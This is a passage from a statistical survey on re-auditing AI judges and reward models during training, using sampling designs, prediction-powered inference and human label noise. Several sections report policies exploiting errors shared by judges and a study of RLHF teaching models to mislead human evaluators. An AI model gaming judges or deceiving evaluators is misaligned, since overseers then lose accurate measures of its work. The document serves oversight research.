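The method uses data to choose the mixture of active and uniform sampling. People first label an initial batch, which the team uses to model how large the errors are on different kinds of item. The method then calculates the variance for a range of mixtures, from purely active to purely uniform. Because the error model may be wrong, the method assumes the worst error within a set limit and picks the mixture with the lowest variance under that assumption. A poor error model pushes the choice towards uniform sampling.

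If the team has enough data and estimates the best mixture accurately, the mixture gives an estimate at least as precise as uniform or active sampling alone. Li and colleagues tested the method on three sets of human-annotated text about political bias, politeness and misinformation. They based the initial chances of selection on GPT-4o's stated confidence, which was often too high. The mixture was essentially never worse than uniform or active sampling, and sometimes clearly better than both. However, its performance depends on the limit for the error model, and Li and colleagues leave open how best to set that limit.

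Some later methods keep this safeguard. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which updates its predictions after each label, mixes in uniform sampling in its experiments so that every item keeps a positive chance of selection. The safeguard is still needed when the judge is good. *Adaptive Sampling of Costly Outcomes in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2026) shows that accurate predictions combined with a poor model of their errors can still lead to inefficient sampling. It also shows that an initial random sample causes a lasting loss of efficiency if it remains a fixed share of the total, because the design never quite matches the ideal one. For a judge under training pressure, that loss seems acceptable.

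### How much does choosing by uncertainty gain?

Active sampling may have little practical gain over uniform sampling. In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) reran Zrnic and Candès's code on the survey data and varied the share of uniform sampling in the mixture. Purely uniform sampling gave slightly narrower confidence intervals than the equal mixture used in the original experiment. They found a similar pattern on two other real datasets and a synthetic one.

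Sfyraki and Wang also prove a result about sampling that adapts over time. Suppose the team sets the chance p of labelling the next output before looking at it, using only what it learned from earlier ones. The part of the variance that depends on p is then

(average squared error) / p.

This falls as p rises, whatever the size of the error, so the best p is always the highest rate the budget allows. A learning algorithm that adjusts p settles on that constant rate, and past uncertainty scores give no reason to change it.

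The proof doesn't cover methods that use the current output to decide whether to label it, as uncertainty-based sampling normally does. The evidence on those methods is experimental. On four datasets, the constant rate gave intervals about as narrow as the uncertainty-based mixture did, and marginally narrower on two. Both did better than a baseline that never updated its prediction model, so updating the model with new labels seems to have helped more than choosing items by uncertainty.

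The proof also assumes that the items come from a fixed distribution and that the same maximum rate applies throughout. Neither assumption suits a training run, where the outputs change and a team can save labels for later. It still makes sense to collect more labels after a round where the judge's errors rise sharply. Sfyraki and Wang do show that a team without trustworthy uncertainty scores loses little by sampling uniformly within each re-audit.

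### Errors that all the judges share

In disagreement-based selection, people label the outputs on which several judges give different verdicts. When two judges disagree about whether an answer is correct, one must be wrong, so each label exposes a mistake. The main objection is that people never see the mistakes that all the judges share.

Zhou measured how common those mistakes are by having judges from three model families grade the same mathematics answers and checking their grades against an answer key. This table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted before and after one round of training against the Qwen judge.

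| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three together | 44% | 55% |

If the judges made mistakes independently, all three would accept a wrong answer after training 47% of the time, the product of their individual rates. That would be about 497 of the roughly 1,050 wrong answers, but all three actually accepted 581. Requiring a unanimous verdict was barely stricter than using Llama alone. These figures come from the run with the smallest effect. Averaged over three runs, the unanimous panel accepted 65% of wrong answers.

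A team that labelled only disputed answers in this run could have found at most 45% of the wrong ones after training, compared with 56% before, so the method missed more errors as the judge got worse. Many of the shared errors were also new. After training, all three judges accepted 255 answers for which they had not all accepted the corresponding answer before training. In 117 of these cases, none of them had accepted the earlier answer.

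People would have done best to label answers that the whole panel accepted. Zhou's figures imply that the panel unanimously accepted about 170 correct answers along with the 581 wrong ones, so roughly three-quarters of these answers were wrong. People labelling 20 of them at random would have found about 15 mistakes.

Using the panel's unanimous verdict as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. Qwen3 14B, a larger judge not used in training, also accepted more wrong answers, up from 56% to 85%. Adding a new judge to the panel after training would therefore have revealed only some of the shared errors.

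Judges can share errors even before any training. Using hidden tests as the reference on programming problems, Zhou found that three judges all accepted the same 16.4% of wrong programs, 2.38 times the rate expected if their mistakes were independent. A re-audit should therefore include a random sample of outputs that all the judges accepted, even if the team wants to concentrate on disputed ones.

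### Choosing labels to improve the judge

Labels for a judge refresh need to improve the judge, but they don't have to be a representative sample of the policy's outputs. An output the judge already grades correctly adds little to a refresh, though a re-audit needs such outputs to measure how often the judge is right. Zrnic and Candès make the same distinction when they separate their method from active learning, which chooses examples to train a better predictor.

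Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for labels that an AI judge probably got wrong. Their method works in repeated rounds.

1. GPT-4o labels every comparison in a dataset, and the team trains a reward model on those labels.
2. The reward model scores both responses in each comparison. The team subtracts the score of the response that GPT-4o rejected from the score of the one it preferred, and ranks the comparisons by this difference.
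3. A large positive difference means that GPT-4o's label fits the general pattern in the data, so the team keeps it. People label comparisons near the bottom of the ranking, where the reward model finds little support for GPT-4o's choice or contradicts it. At the very bottom, the method reverses the label without consulting anyone.
4. The team trains a new reward model on the human labels and the most trustworthy AI labels, and repeats the process.

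On HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with an AI assistant, accuracy rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o to 89.6%, with human labels on 6% of the data. On the TL;DR summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels on 7%. When people labeled 6% of the data, the gain per human label was 15.9 times that of random selection on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times on TL;DR.

Selection alone did not produce these gains. The method also repeats each human label four times in the training data and leaves out doubtful AI labels. Without those two steps, five rounds of targeted labelling raised accuracy on HH-RLHF only from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. (Both runs started from labels by the weaker GPT-4o mini.)

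The reference labels may also have favoured the method. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels, reversed the labels it disagreed with (25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR), and treated the result as the human standard. A policy trained on the reversed labels did better than one trained on the originals, so many of the reversals were probably right. But labels edited by one reward model should be easier for another to match. The method also needs a lot of human labels for a re-audit, since 6% of HH-RLHF is nearly 10,000 labels.

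*AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) works with far fewer human labels. It starts with a judge's verdicts on pairs of answers and estimates, for each pair, the probability that people would agree with the verdict. A small network learns to make this estimate from the pairs that people have labelled. The method then uses the labelled pairs to update its estimates for similar unlabelled ones, sends uncertain pairs to people and repeats the process. At the end, it reverses the verdicts that are probably wrong.

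On 2,949 coding comparisons with human preferences, AURA raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 63.9% to 67.2% with about 101 human labels. Four standard methods using 590 labels each slightly lowered its accuracy. AURA helped a weaker judge, Qwen2.5 7B, much more, raising its accuracy from 53.7% to 77.7% with about 279 labels. However, its results varied by almost 10 points between runs with that judge.

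Choosing the pairs carefully accounted for little of this improvement. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, targeted labels improved accuracy by 3.33 points and randomly chosen ones by 2.80. When Zhang and colleagues left the network untrained, targeted labels gained only 1.17 points, compared with 2.59 for random ones. Targeting can therefore do worse than random selection when the method hasn't yet learned where the judge goes wrong.

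Uncertainty-based selection can also leave a model with an unbalanced set of examples. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing training labels for a tool that ranks job applications, using 300 synthetic CVs with known relevance and repeating each test 20 times. After 120 labels, the tool's scores had a rank correlation with true relevance of 0.954 under both uniform and stratified sampling, but 0.910 under uncertainty-based sampling. Uncertainty-based sampling had chosen about 22 relevant CVs on average, compared with about 60 for the other two methods. The paper attributes part of the gap to how the tool combines its scores, and ranking CVs is a different task from judging a policy's outputs. Still, a refresh that uses only borderline cases may leave the judge with too few examples of clearly good work.

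### Unfamiliar outputs and close calls

A judge may be uncertain because an output is unlike anything in its training data, or because two responses are about equally good. Human labels help more in the first case. In the second, people may disagree too, and a label does little to improve the judge.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, measure unfamiliarity separately. Their reward model compares two responses and calculates how far the comparison lies from its training data. When this distance exceeds a threshold, the system sends the comparison to a slower and stronger judge, DeepSeek-R1. This table shows accuracy on two public tests of reward models. In each test, random selection and selection by unfamiliarity sent the same number of comparisons to DeepSeek-R1.

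| Comparisons sent to DeepSeek-R1 | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 68.0% |
| 42.5% or 44.1%, chosen at random | 89.1% | 77.1% |
| 42.5% or 44.1%, most unfamiliar | 91.6% | 81.9% |
| All | 92.3% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending the most unfamiliar 42.5% of comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 captured most of the benefit of sending all of them. The effect on trained policies was smaller. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended instructions graded by an AI judge, the policy's win rate was 28.1% with the reward model alone, 29.8% when the system sent the most unfamiliar 18% of comparisons to DeepSeek-R1, and 28.5% when it sent about as many at random.

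Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain comparisons to human annotators instead, but didn't test this. The approach would suit a training run because it directs annotators to outputs that the reward model's training data doesn't cover. The stronger judge can't replace the annotators in a re-audit because it may share the reward model's weaknesses.

### One batch for both purposes

A team can combine these aims by sampling disputed outputs more heavily while still sampling the rest. Suppose three judges, including the one used in training, have graded 10,000 current outputs, and people can label 300. The team could draw at random within each group as follows.

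| Panel's verdict | Outputs | Human labels | Outputs represented by each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three accept | 7,000 | 175 | 40 |
| Disputed | 2,000 | 100 | 20 |
| All three reject | 1,000 | 25 | 40 |

A uniform sample of 300 would include about 60 disputed outputs, so this design gives the judge 40 more to learn from. More than half the labels still go to outputs on which the panel agrees, where any shared errors would be. The weights in the last column let the team use every label to estimate the training judge's error rates. No study has tested this split, and the best proportions will depend on how often the panel is unanimously wrong, which a team can learn from its first re-audit.

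The same design works with other groups, such as outputs with very high importance weights.

Random selection within each group is essential. If people label only the 300 most uncertain outputs, the other outputs have no chance of selection, and weighting can't correct for their absence. The bottom-of-the-ranking rule in RLTHF has this limitation, so its labels can be used to train a judge but not to evaluate one. A team can still use such a rule if it collects those labels as a separate batch and leaves them out of the re-audit.

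## How many human labels does a re-audit need?

The figure of 300 labels in the last example was arbitrary. The number a team needs depends mainly on the size of the change it wants to detect. If the judge is still fairly accurate, about 110 labels are usually enough to detect a ten-point change in how far it overstates the policy's pass rate, and about 445 for a five-point change. Detecting a collapse like the one in Zhou's experiment takes about 30 labels.

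These figures come from standard formulas, which treat every human label as correct. The experiments in this section use simulated data, votes from Chatbot Arena visitors, and essays graded by trained raters. None of them involved auditing a judge during training.

### Correcting the judge's pass rate

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from a simple fact:

true pass rate = judge's pass rate − judge's average error.

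The judge's error on an output is +1 if it accepts a bad output, −1 if it rejects a good one, and 0 if it agrees with people. A judge can score thousands of outputs cheaply, so the team can measure its pass rate almost exactly and needs human labels only to estimate the average error.

Suppose the judge scores 10,400 outputs from the current policy and people label 400 of them, chosen at random. The judge accepts 79% of the 10,000 unlabelled outputs. Among the 400 labelled ones, it wrongly accepts 48 and wrongly rejects 12, so its average error is (48 − 12) / 400 = 0.09. The estimated true pass rate is 0.79 − 0.09 = 0.70. (If some outputs had a higher chance of selection than others, the team would have to weight the errors accordingly.)

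The labelled outputs must come from the current policy, because this correction goes out of date as error rates do. If further training raises the judge's pass rate to 90% while the true rate stays at 70%, the old labels still give a correction of 9 points, so the estimate is 81%. Scoring more outputs with the judge wouldn't fix this error, because it comes from the outdated correction.

### How much the judge's scores help

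*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* gives the variance of the PPI estimate. With n unlabelled outputs and m labelled ones, it is

p(1 − p)/n + [a + r − (p − θ)²]/m.

Here p is the judge's pass rate, θ is the true pass rate, and a and r are the shares of all outputs that the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects. The expression in square brackets is the variance of the judge's error on a single output. The error is +1 for a wrong acceptance, −1 for a wrong rejection and 0 otherwise, so its average is p − θ and the average of its square is a + r. The variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average, or a + r − (p − θ)².

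In the example, a is 0.12 and r is 0.03. The error variance is 0.15 − 0.09² = 0.142, and the variance of the estimate is

0.79 × 0.21 / 10,000 + 0.142 / 400 = 0.00037.

The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.019. With the 400 human labels alone, the variance would be 0.70 × 0.30 / 400, which gives a standard error of 0.023. To match PPI without the judge, people would have to label about 566 outputs.

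About 95% of the remaining variance comes from the labelled outputs, so having the judge score ten times as many outputs would barely reduce the standard error.

A weaker judge can make the estimate less precise than human labels alone. Suppose the true pass rate is still 70%, but the judge wrongly accepts 20% of all outputs and wrongly rejects 10%. Its pass rate is 80%, and its error variance is 0.30 − 0.10² = 0.29, compared with a variance of 0.21 for the human labels. With 400 labels, the standard error is 0.027 with plain PPI and 0.023 without the judge. Plain PPI would need about 820 labels to bring the standard error back to 0.019.

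A team that keeps using plain PPI may therefore need more human labels for each re-audit as the judge declines. But the error variance doesn't always rise when a judge gets worse. With the rounded figures from Zhou's experiment, it falls from 0.27 before training to 0.22 after, because the judge ends up accepting almost everything. If a judge accepts every output, its errors are the bad outputs, so correcting them means counting the bad outputs by hand, and the variance per label is the same as without a judge. In Zhou's experiment, the variance without a judge is 0.16, so plain PPI would have done worse than human labels alone both before and after training.

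### Giving a weak judge less weight

PPI++ is a version of PPI that adjusts how much the judge counts. The estimate is

average human label + λ × (judge's pass rate on unlabelled outputs − judge's pass rate on labelled outputs).

With λ = 0, the estimate uses only human labels, and with λ = 1 it is plain PPI. The term in brackets corrects for chance differences between the labelled outputs and the rest. Suppose people rate 71% of the labelled outputs as good, and the judge accepts 81% of the labelled outputs but 79% of the unlabelled ones. The labelled outputs are probably slightly better than average, so the estimate should be a little below 71%.

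For pass-or-fail verdicts, the best weight is

λ = [n / (n + m)] × (share of accepted outputs that are good − share of rejected outputs that are good).

For the fairly accurate judge, 85% of accepted outputs and 14% of rejected ones are good, so λ, the weight PPI++ gives the judge's labels, is about 0.68. For the weak judge, 75% of accepted outputs and 50% of rejected ones are good, so λ is about 0.24. The standard errors become 0.018 and 0.022, both smaller than with human labels alone. With PPI++, a re-audit needs more human labels as the judge gets worse, but no more than it would need without the judge.

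Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, uses a formula that converts this benefit into human labels:

effective number of labels = m / [1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N)],

where N is the total number of outputs and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. The fairly accurate judge has a ρ² of 0.39, which makes 400 labels worth about 643. The weak judge has a ρ² of 0.05, which makes them worth about 419.

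In Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a ρ² of 0.4 increased the effective number of labels by about half. When ρ² was below 0.2, the gain was too small to rely on. Small audits gain few labels. With 30 human labels, 300 outputs and a ρ² of 0.4, the formula gives a gain equivalent to only 17 labels.

The guarantee that PPI++ does no worse than human labels alone applies to large samples. The team has to estimate λ, and *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that PPI++ relies heavily on the small labelled sample even when judge scores are unlimited. A badly estimated λ can cancel a small benefit from the judge scores. Arawjo's software therefore moves the estimate of λ towards a more stable value when labels are few, which loses a little precision when the judge is very good.

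### Why correcting with error rates is less precise

Lee and colleagues' error-rate correction, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction, divides by the judge's discrimination, so it becomes unstable when discrimination is low.

This table applies the variance formulas to the two judges, with 400 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled outputs. The fairly accurate judge has a discrimination of 0.56, and the weak one 0.19. The "equivalent labels" columns show how many human labels would give the same precision without a judge.

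| Method | Fairly accurate judge: standard error | Equivalent labels | Weak judge: standard error | Equivalent labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.023 | 400 | 0.023 | 400 |
| Plain PPI | 0.019 | 566 | 0.027 | 283 |
| PPI++ | 0.018 | 643 | 0.022 | 419 |
| Error-rate correction | 0.029 | 243 | 0.105 | 19 |

With the weak judge, 400 labels are only as informative as 19 after the error-rate correction. Zhou's judge had a discrimination of about 0.05 after training, which would give a standard error of about 0.28 and a margin of error above 50 percentage points.

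The correction does badly even with the fairly accurate judge because it uses the random sample of labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, ignoring the sample's direct evidence of what share of outputs is good. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, in large samples, plain PPI is always more precise than the error-rate correction unless the judge is perfect. It also shows that PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any standard method can be for pass-or-fail verdicts.

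The paper tested these methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges, and a random 10% of the votes, roughly 41 to 49 per comparison, served as human labels. The 90% confidence intervals for Claude's win rate averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with plain PPI, and 76 to 96 with the error-rate correction. Uncorrected judge scores were sometimes so biased that their intervals never contained the true win rate.

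But a standard interval computed from the same number of human votes, without a judge, would be only about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges' discrimination ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, so they could add little information. For an audit of this size with judges this weak, the team could just count the human labels.

A team can apply the error-rate correction without new labels by reusing old error rates, but the result can be less accurate than the raw scores. Fiedler simulated a comparison of two models whose true accuracy differed by five points, and corrected both with the same error rates. When the judge's discrimination was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the corrected comparison was more biased than the raw scores, and its confidence intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++ with separate labels for each model remained fairly accurate.

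Another approach keeps the error rates but restricts each one to a range calculated from the human labels. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the judge's two error rates, within these ranges, together with the policy's failure rate. They choose the combination that best explains both the human labels and the judge's scores. If the judge accepted 5 of 12 bad outputs, for example, its false-positive rate would have to be between roughly 0.28 and 0.58, and more labels would narrow that range.

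The limits introduce some bias but reduce the variance. The method's mean squared error, which counts both, was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence did up to about 30% better than its strongest competitor, a gain comparable to around 40% more labels. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. The method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same model, so a team shouldn't reuse limits from an earlier audit.

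### How many labels it takes to detect a change

A team can work out in advance how many labels it needs. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real change,

labels needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance per label / (size of change)².

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. Halving the size of the change to be detected quadruples the number of labels needed.

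This table gives the number of labels needed to detect a change in the policy's true pass rate from a known baseline. It assumes that the judge has scored so many outputs that only the human labels limit precision.

| Size of change | Plain PPI, fairly accurate judge (variance 0.142) | Human labels alone (0.21) | Plain PPI, weak judge (0.29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 111 | 165 | 227 |
| 5 points | 445 | 659 | 909 |
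| 2 points | 2,780 | 4,120 | 5,680 |

With 10,000 unlabelled outputs, the 445 figure rises to about 470. The PPI columns also apply to detecting a change in the judge's average error, which is often the purpose of a re-audit. This use requires no unlabelled outputs.

The baseline is rarely known exactly, because it comes from an earlier audit with its own sampling error. If the two audits are the same size, this error doubles the number of labels needed in each, so detecting a five-point change takes about 890 labels before training and 890 after. If the first audit had 1,000 labels, the second needs about 800. If the first had only 200, no number of new labels is enough, because the baseline is too uncertain. A team that plans to re-audit should therefore make its first calibration set larger than it would for a single measurement.

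Testing the false-positive rate directly can take fewer labels than testing the average error. The fairly accurate judge accepts 40% of bad outputs, and 30% of the policy's outputs are bad. If training raises the false-positive rate to 50%, the judge's average error rises by three points, and detecting that rise would take about 1,240 labels. Detecting the rise in the false-positive rate takes about 190 bad outputs, or around 630 random labels. If only 10% of outputs were bad, finding that many would take about 1,900 random labels, though stratifying by the judge's verdict can reduce this number.

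Large failures take far fewer labels to detect. In Zhou's experiment, the false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.91 in one round. An audit with about 25 wrong outputs would detect that change at least 80% of the time. Since about 80% of the policy's outputs were wrong, labeling around 30 random outputs would provide enough wrong ones.

All these figures assume a single planned test. A team that tests after every round needs a method that allows for repeated checks, such as an e-process.

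### How small can an audit be?

Arawjo's open-source package evalstats doesn't report PPI results with fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each version or group that a team compares. The limit of 15 is partly a judgment call. It is based on simulations in which false alarms were hardest to control with 15 labels, and on earlier findings that PPI can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few labels.

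These minimums keep the statistics reasonably trustworthy, but a small audit can still miss large changes. With an error variance of 0.142 and a known baseline, 30 labels can reliably detect only changes of at least about 19 points, and 15 labels only changes of at least about 27.

Small samples also make some confidence intervals unreliable. The bootstrap, a common way to calculate an interval, repeatedly draws new samples from the original one and measures how much the result varies. Arawjo tested it on simulated pass-or-fail data with true pass rates from 2% to 98%. Its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 69% of the time with 15 observations and 91% with 100. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, stayed close to 95% throughout. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 observations. Fiedler's check of whether a judge's discrimination differs between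 two models uses bootstrap intervals, so this advice applies to it.

Perfect agreement in a small sample can also mislead. If the judge agrees with people on all 30 labelled outputs, the estimated error variance is zero, and PPI treats the judge as perfect. But a judge that disagrees with people on nearly 10% of outputs has about a 5% chance of matching all 30 labels. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary outputs to the labelled sample, one that the judge wrongly accepted and one that it wrongly rejected. This leaves the average error at zero but widens the interval.

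Comparing two versions of a policy on the same prompts makes better use of a few labels, because differences in prompt difficulty cancel out. In a simulated example, Arawjo compared two versions of a tool that gives written feedback on practice job interviews, using the same 60 sessions for both and 15 human labels for each. The newer version was better by 1.5 points out of 25, but its feedback was shorter and the judge favoured longer feedback. The judge's scores put the newer version 0.08 points behind. After correction, it was 1.43 points ahead, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32. However, the correction reversed the judge's verdict in only about 63% of 60 repetitions, so a re-audit with 15 labels per version could easily have missed the improvement.

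A judge's overall agreement with people doesn't show whether a team can skip the correction. Arawjo averaged the scores of six AI judges on 860 student essays about four topics. On the labelled sample, Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.66, a value researchers usually call substantial. The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), while trained raters' scores did not (p = 0.47). The judges overrated essays on one topic and slightly underrated those on another. When Arawjo corrected the scores using 30 human labels per topic, the difference was no longer significant. Comparing two versions of a policy could produce the same kind of false difference if the judge favours one version's style.

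The correction works only if the labelled outputs are not used to improve the judge. Arawjo warns that even reading the disagreements and adjusting the grading prompt by hand makes the judge look better on those outputs than on new ones.

### Ranking several versions with few comparisons

A team may want to know which of several saved versions of a policy people prefer, without needing an exact pass rate for each. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses many AI judgments to reduce the number of human comparisons needed to find the preferred version.

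The method first removes each judge's tendency to favour the first or second response shown, then combines several judges' preferences into a consensus score for each candidate. The simplest version, called anchoring, then uses the human comparisons to estimate a single number for how strongly people's preferences follow the consensus. Ranking ten candidates from human comparisons alone means estimating nine independent numbers, so in theory anchoring should reduce the error in predicting human choices about ninefold, provided that people share the judges' ranking.

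A simulation with ten candidates, four judges and 20,000 AI comparisons roughly matched this prediction. With 200 or fewer human comparisons, anchoring reduced the prediction error by a factor of 8 to 14. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, rose from 0.75 to 0.98. But the simulated people's preferences exactly matched the judges' consensus, which is the most favourable case for anchoring.

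When Cai and colleagues gave the simulated people preferences that the consensus didn't capture, anchoring stopped improving as they added human comparisons. An adaptive version handles this better by choosing the weight on the AI judgments that best predicts held-out human comparisons. In another simulation, with 800 human comparisons and judges that made consistent mistakes on particular pairs, the adaptive version reached a tau of 0.91 to 0.93. Human comparisons alone gave 0.89, and anchoring gave 0.78 to 0.90, depending on the number of AI comparisons.

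They also ranked 20 models from Chatbot Arena using 21 judges. With human votes alone, the ranking method needed at least 800 votes to work in every random split of the data. With fewer votes, some models or groups of models in some splits had won or lost every comparison with the rest, so the method couldn't give them finite scores. Both versions of DIAL produced rankings close to the one from held-out human votes, even with far fewer human votes to work from.

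None of these models had been trained against the judges. During training, the consensus could favour whichever version best exploits the judges' shared errors. Cai and colleagues provide a test of whether human preferences fit the consensus. On non-English prompts from Chatbot Arena, the test rejected the overall consensus in every split where they could run it, while a consensus estimated from those prompts alone passed. But the test needs a ranking from human comparisons alone, and 200 non-English votes were enough to produce one in only 38% of splits. A team with very few labels therefore can't use the test to check whether it is safe to rely on the judges.

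## How far can the human labels be trusted?

Human labels contain mistakes, and their effect on a re-audit depends on whether the judge makes the same ones. Random mistakes usually make the judge look less reliable than it is and hide part of any change in its reliability. Mistakes that people share with the judge are more dangerous because they can make a failing judge look accurate. Extra labels reduce random error, but finding shared mistakes takes expert review or an objective answer to check against.

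Most of the evidence comes from experiments with real annotators, though none of them followed annotators' errors through a series of re-audits.

### What random mistakes do to a re-audit

Suppose a judge is right about 90% of outputs and people are right about 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. If the judge's accuracy falls to 80%, agreement falls only to 68%. With a human error rate of h,

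measured agreement − 0.5 = (judge's accuracy − 0.5) × (1 − 2h).

Noise therefore pulls agreement towards 50%, the rate coin-flip labels would give. In the example, a ten-point fall shows up as a six-point fall, and detecting it takes about 420 labels instead of about 70.

Labeling errors can distort the false-positive rate more. Suppose 900 of 1,000 outputs are good, and a judge accepts 90% of the good outputs and 30% of the bad ones. If people mislabel 10% of each kind, they label 180 outputs bad, of which 90 are actually bad and 90 are good. The judge accepts 27 of those bad outputs and 81 of those good ones, so its measured false-positive rate is 108/180, or 60%, twice the true rate.

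If only half the outputs were good, the same calculation would give 36%. So when a policy improves from 50% to 90% good outputs, an unchanged judge can seem much more lenient.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that error rates measured against fallible people show how often the judge disagrees with those people, not how often it is wrong. A team can correct for this if it knows how often people err and if their errors are independent of the judge's. In the example, people call 82% of outputs good, and (0.82 − 0.10) / 0.80 recovers the true 90%. But a policy that learns to write convincing wrong answers may fool both people and the judge, in which case their errors are no longer independent.

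### Meta's three-annotator experiment

Nie and colleagues tested how much label noise affects the evaluation of a reward model. Three annotators independently compared each pair of chatbot responses in a sample from user traffic. They trained reward models on different versions of these labels, then tested the models both on one randomly chosen label per pair and on only the pairs where all three annotators agreed.

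Pointwise models score each response separately, while pairwise models compare the two directly. The table gives their accuracy.

| Training labels | Pointwise, single labels | Pointwise, unanimous pairs | Pairwise, single labels | Pairwise, unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 59.01% | 66.84% | 59.10% | 67.08% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.02% | 70.86% | 60.60% | 72.87% |
| All labels, including conflicts | 58.94% | 70.59% | 61.50% | 72.08% |
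| One random label per pair | 60.18% | 70.96% | 60.70% | 72.50% |

Training the pointwise model on unanimous pairs improved it by 4.02 points when tested on unanimous pairs, but seemed to improve it by only 0.01 points when tested on single labels. A team that tested it only on single labels would have concluded that the training had achieved nothing.

Noise probably doesn't explain all of this difference, because it should shrink a gain without erasing it. If half the pairs in the single-label test were unanimous, a four-point gain on those would still raise overall accuracy by two points, unless the model got worse on the disputed pairs. Sampling error may also have contributed. The pairwise models did gain 1.5 to 2.4 points on single labels.

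Noisy labels worked well for training. Models trained on one random label per pair did about as well on test pairs with unanimous labels as models trained only on unanimous pairs. Nie and colleagues caution that this may not hold for tasks that require factual precision.

Labeling errors on close comparisons are more harmful than random ones. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed 30% of the labels used to train two reward models. Reversing the labels on the closest comparisons nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing those on the clearest comparisons left it largely intact.

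### Why not keep only the unanimous labels?

Unanimous labels are cleaner, but they cover only the outputs that people find easy to agree on, which can be a small minority. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) re-examined three sets of human ratings used to test AI judges on software tasks. When three people rated each code summary, all three gave the same score to between 30% and 64% of the summaries, depending on the criterion and programming language. When six people rated each description of a code change, all six agreed on only 8.5% of the descriptions for how well they captured the change, and on 21% for how well they explained the reason for it.

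An audit that drops outputs on which human labelers disagree will probably overstate the judge's reliability across all of the policy's outputs. In Meta's experiment, the untrained pointwise model scored almost eight points higher on unanimous pairs than on single labels. Some of that difference came from cleaner labels, and some probably came from the pairs being easier to judge.

Comparing AI judges with people only on items that human raters dispute can also mislead. He et al. found that AI judges sometimes seemed to outperform people on these items. But a human rater put in the judge's place could gain a similar advantage when the other raters determined which items were disputed. An item counts as disputed only if those other raters disagree with each other, regardless of how the AI judge or its human substitute rates it.

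It is fairer to hold out one rater at a time and measure that person's agreement with the median of the rest. On this measure, the best AI judges from the original studies agreed with the panel less than a typical human did. A re-audit with several human labels per output can use the same baseline to estimate how much agreement is realistic.

### More outputs or more labels per output?

For estimating an average, such as the policy's pass rate, a fixed budget usually goes further on new outputs. Let V be the variance in true quality between outputs, N the variance between labels of the same output, and k the number of labels per output. With a budget of B labels, the variance of the estimated average is

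(kV + N) / B.

This is smallest when k = 1. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) similarly reports that rating n documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating n/2 documents twice each.

The best split between more items and more ratings per item depends on what the team measures. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulated data to compare two models' predictions with human ratings. More items worked better when the metric counted how often each model came closer to the human ratings, while more ratings per item worked better when it measured the average size of the errors.

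A larger sample wouldn't remove the bias in the earlier example's false-positive rate, but extra labels per output would reduce it. If three people label each output and each errs 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. The measured false-positive rate then falls from 60% to 42%, closer to the true 30%. But the same budget covers only a third as many outputs, and majority votes help only if people err independently, so they can't correct a mistake that most people make.

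### When people are misled along with the judge

Suppose 60 of a policy's 100 answers are correct, and people and the judge accept those 60 plus the same 10 wrong answers. After further training, only 50 answers are correct, but people and the judge accept those 50 plus the same 35 wrong answers. The re-audit finds that the judge still agrees with people on every answer and that the pass rate has risen from 70% to 85%, even though the share of correct answers has fallen from 60% to 50%.

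An early experiment suggested that standard training can produce this kind of failure. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, they could run their own tests and had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

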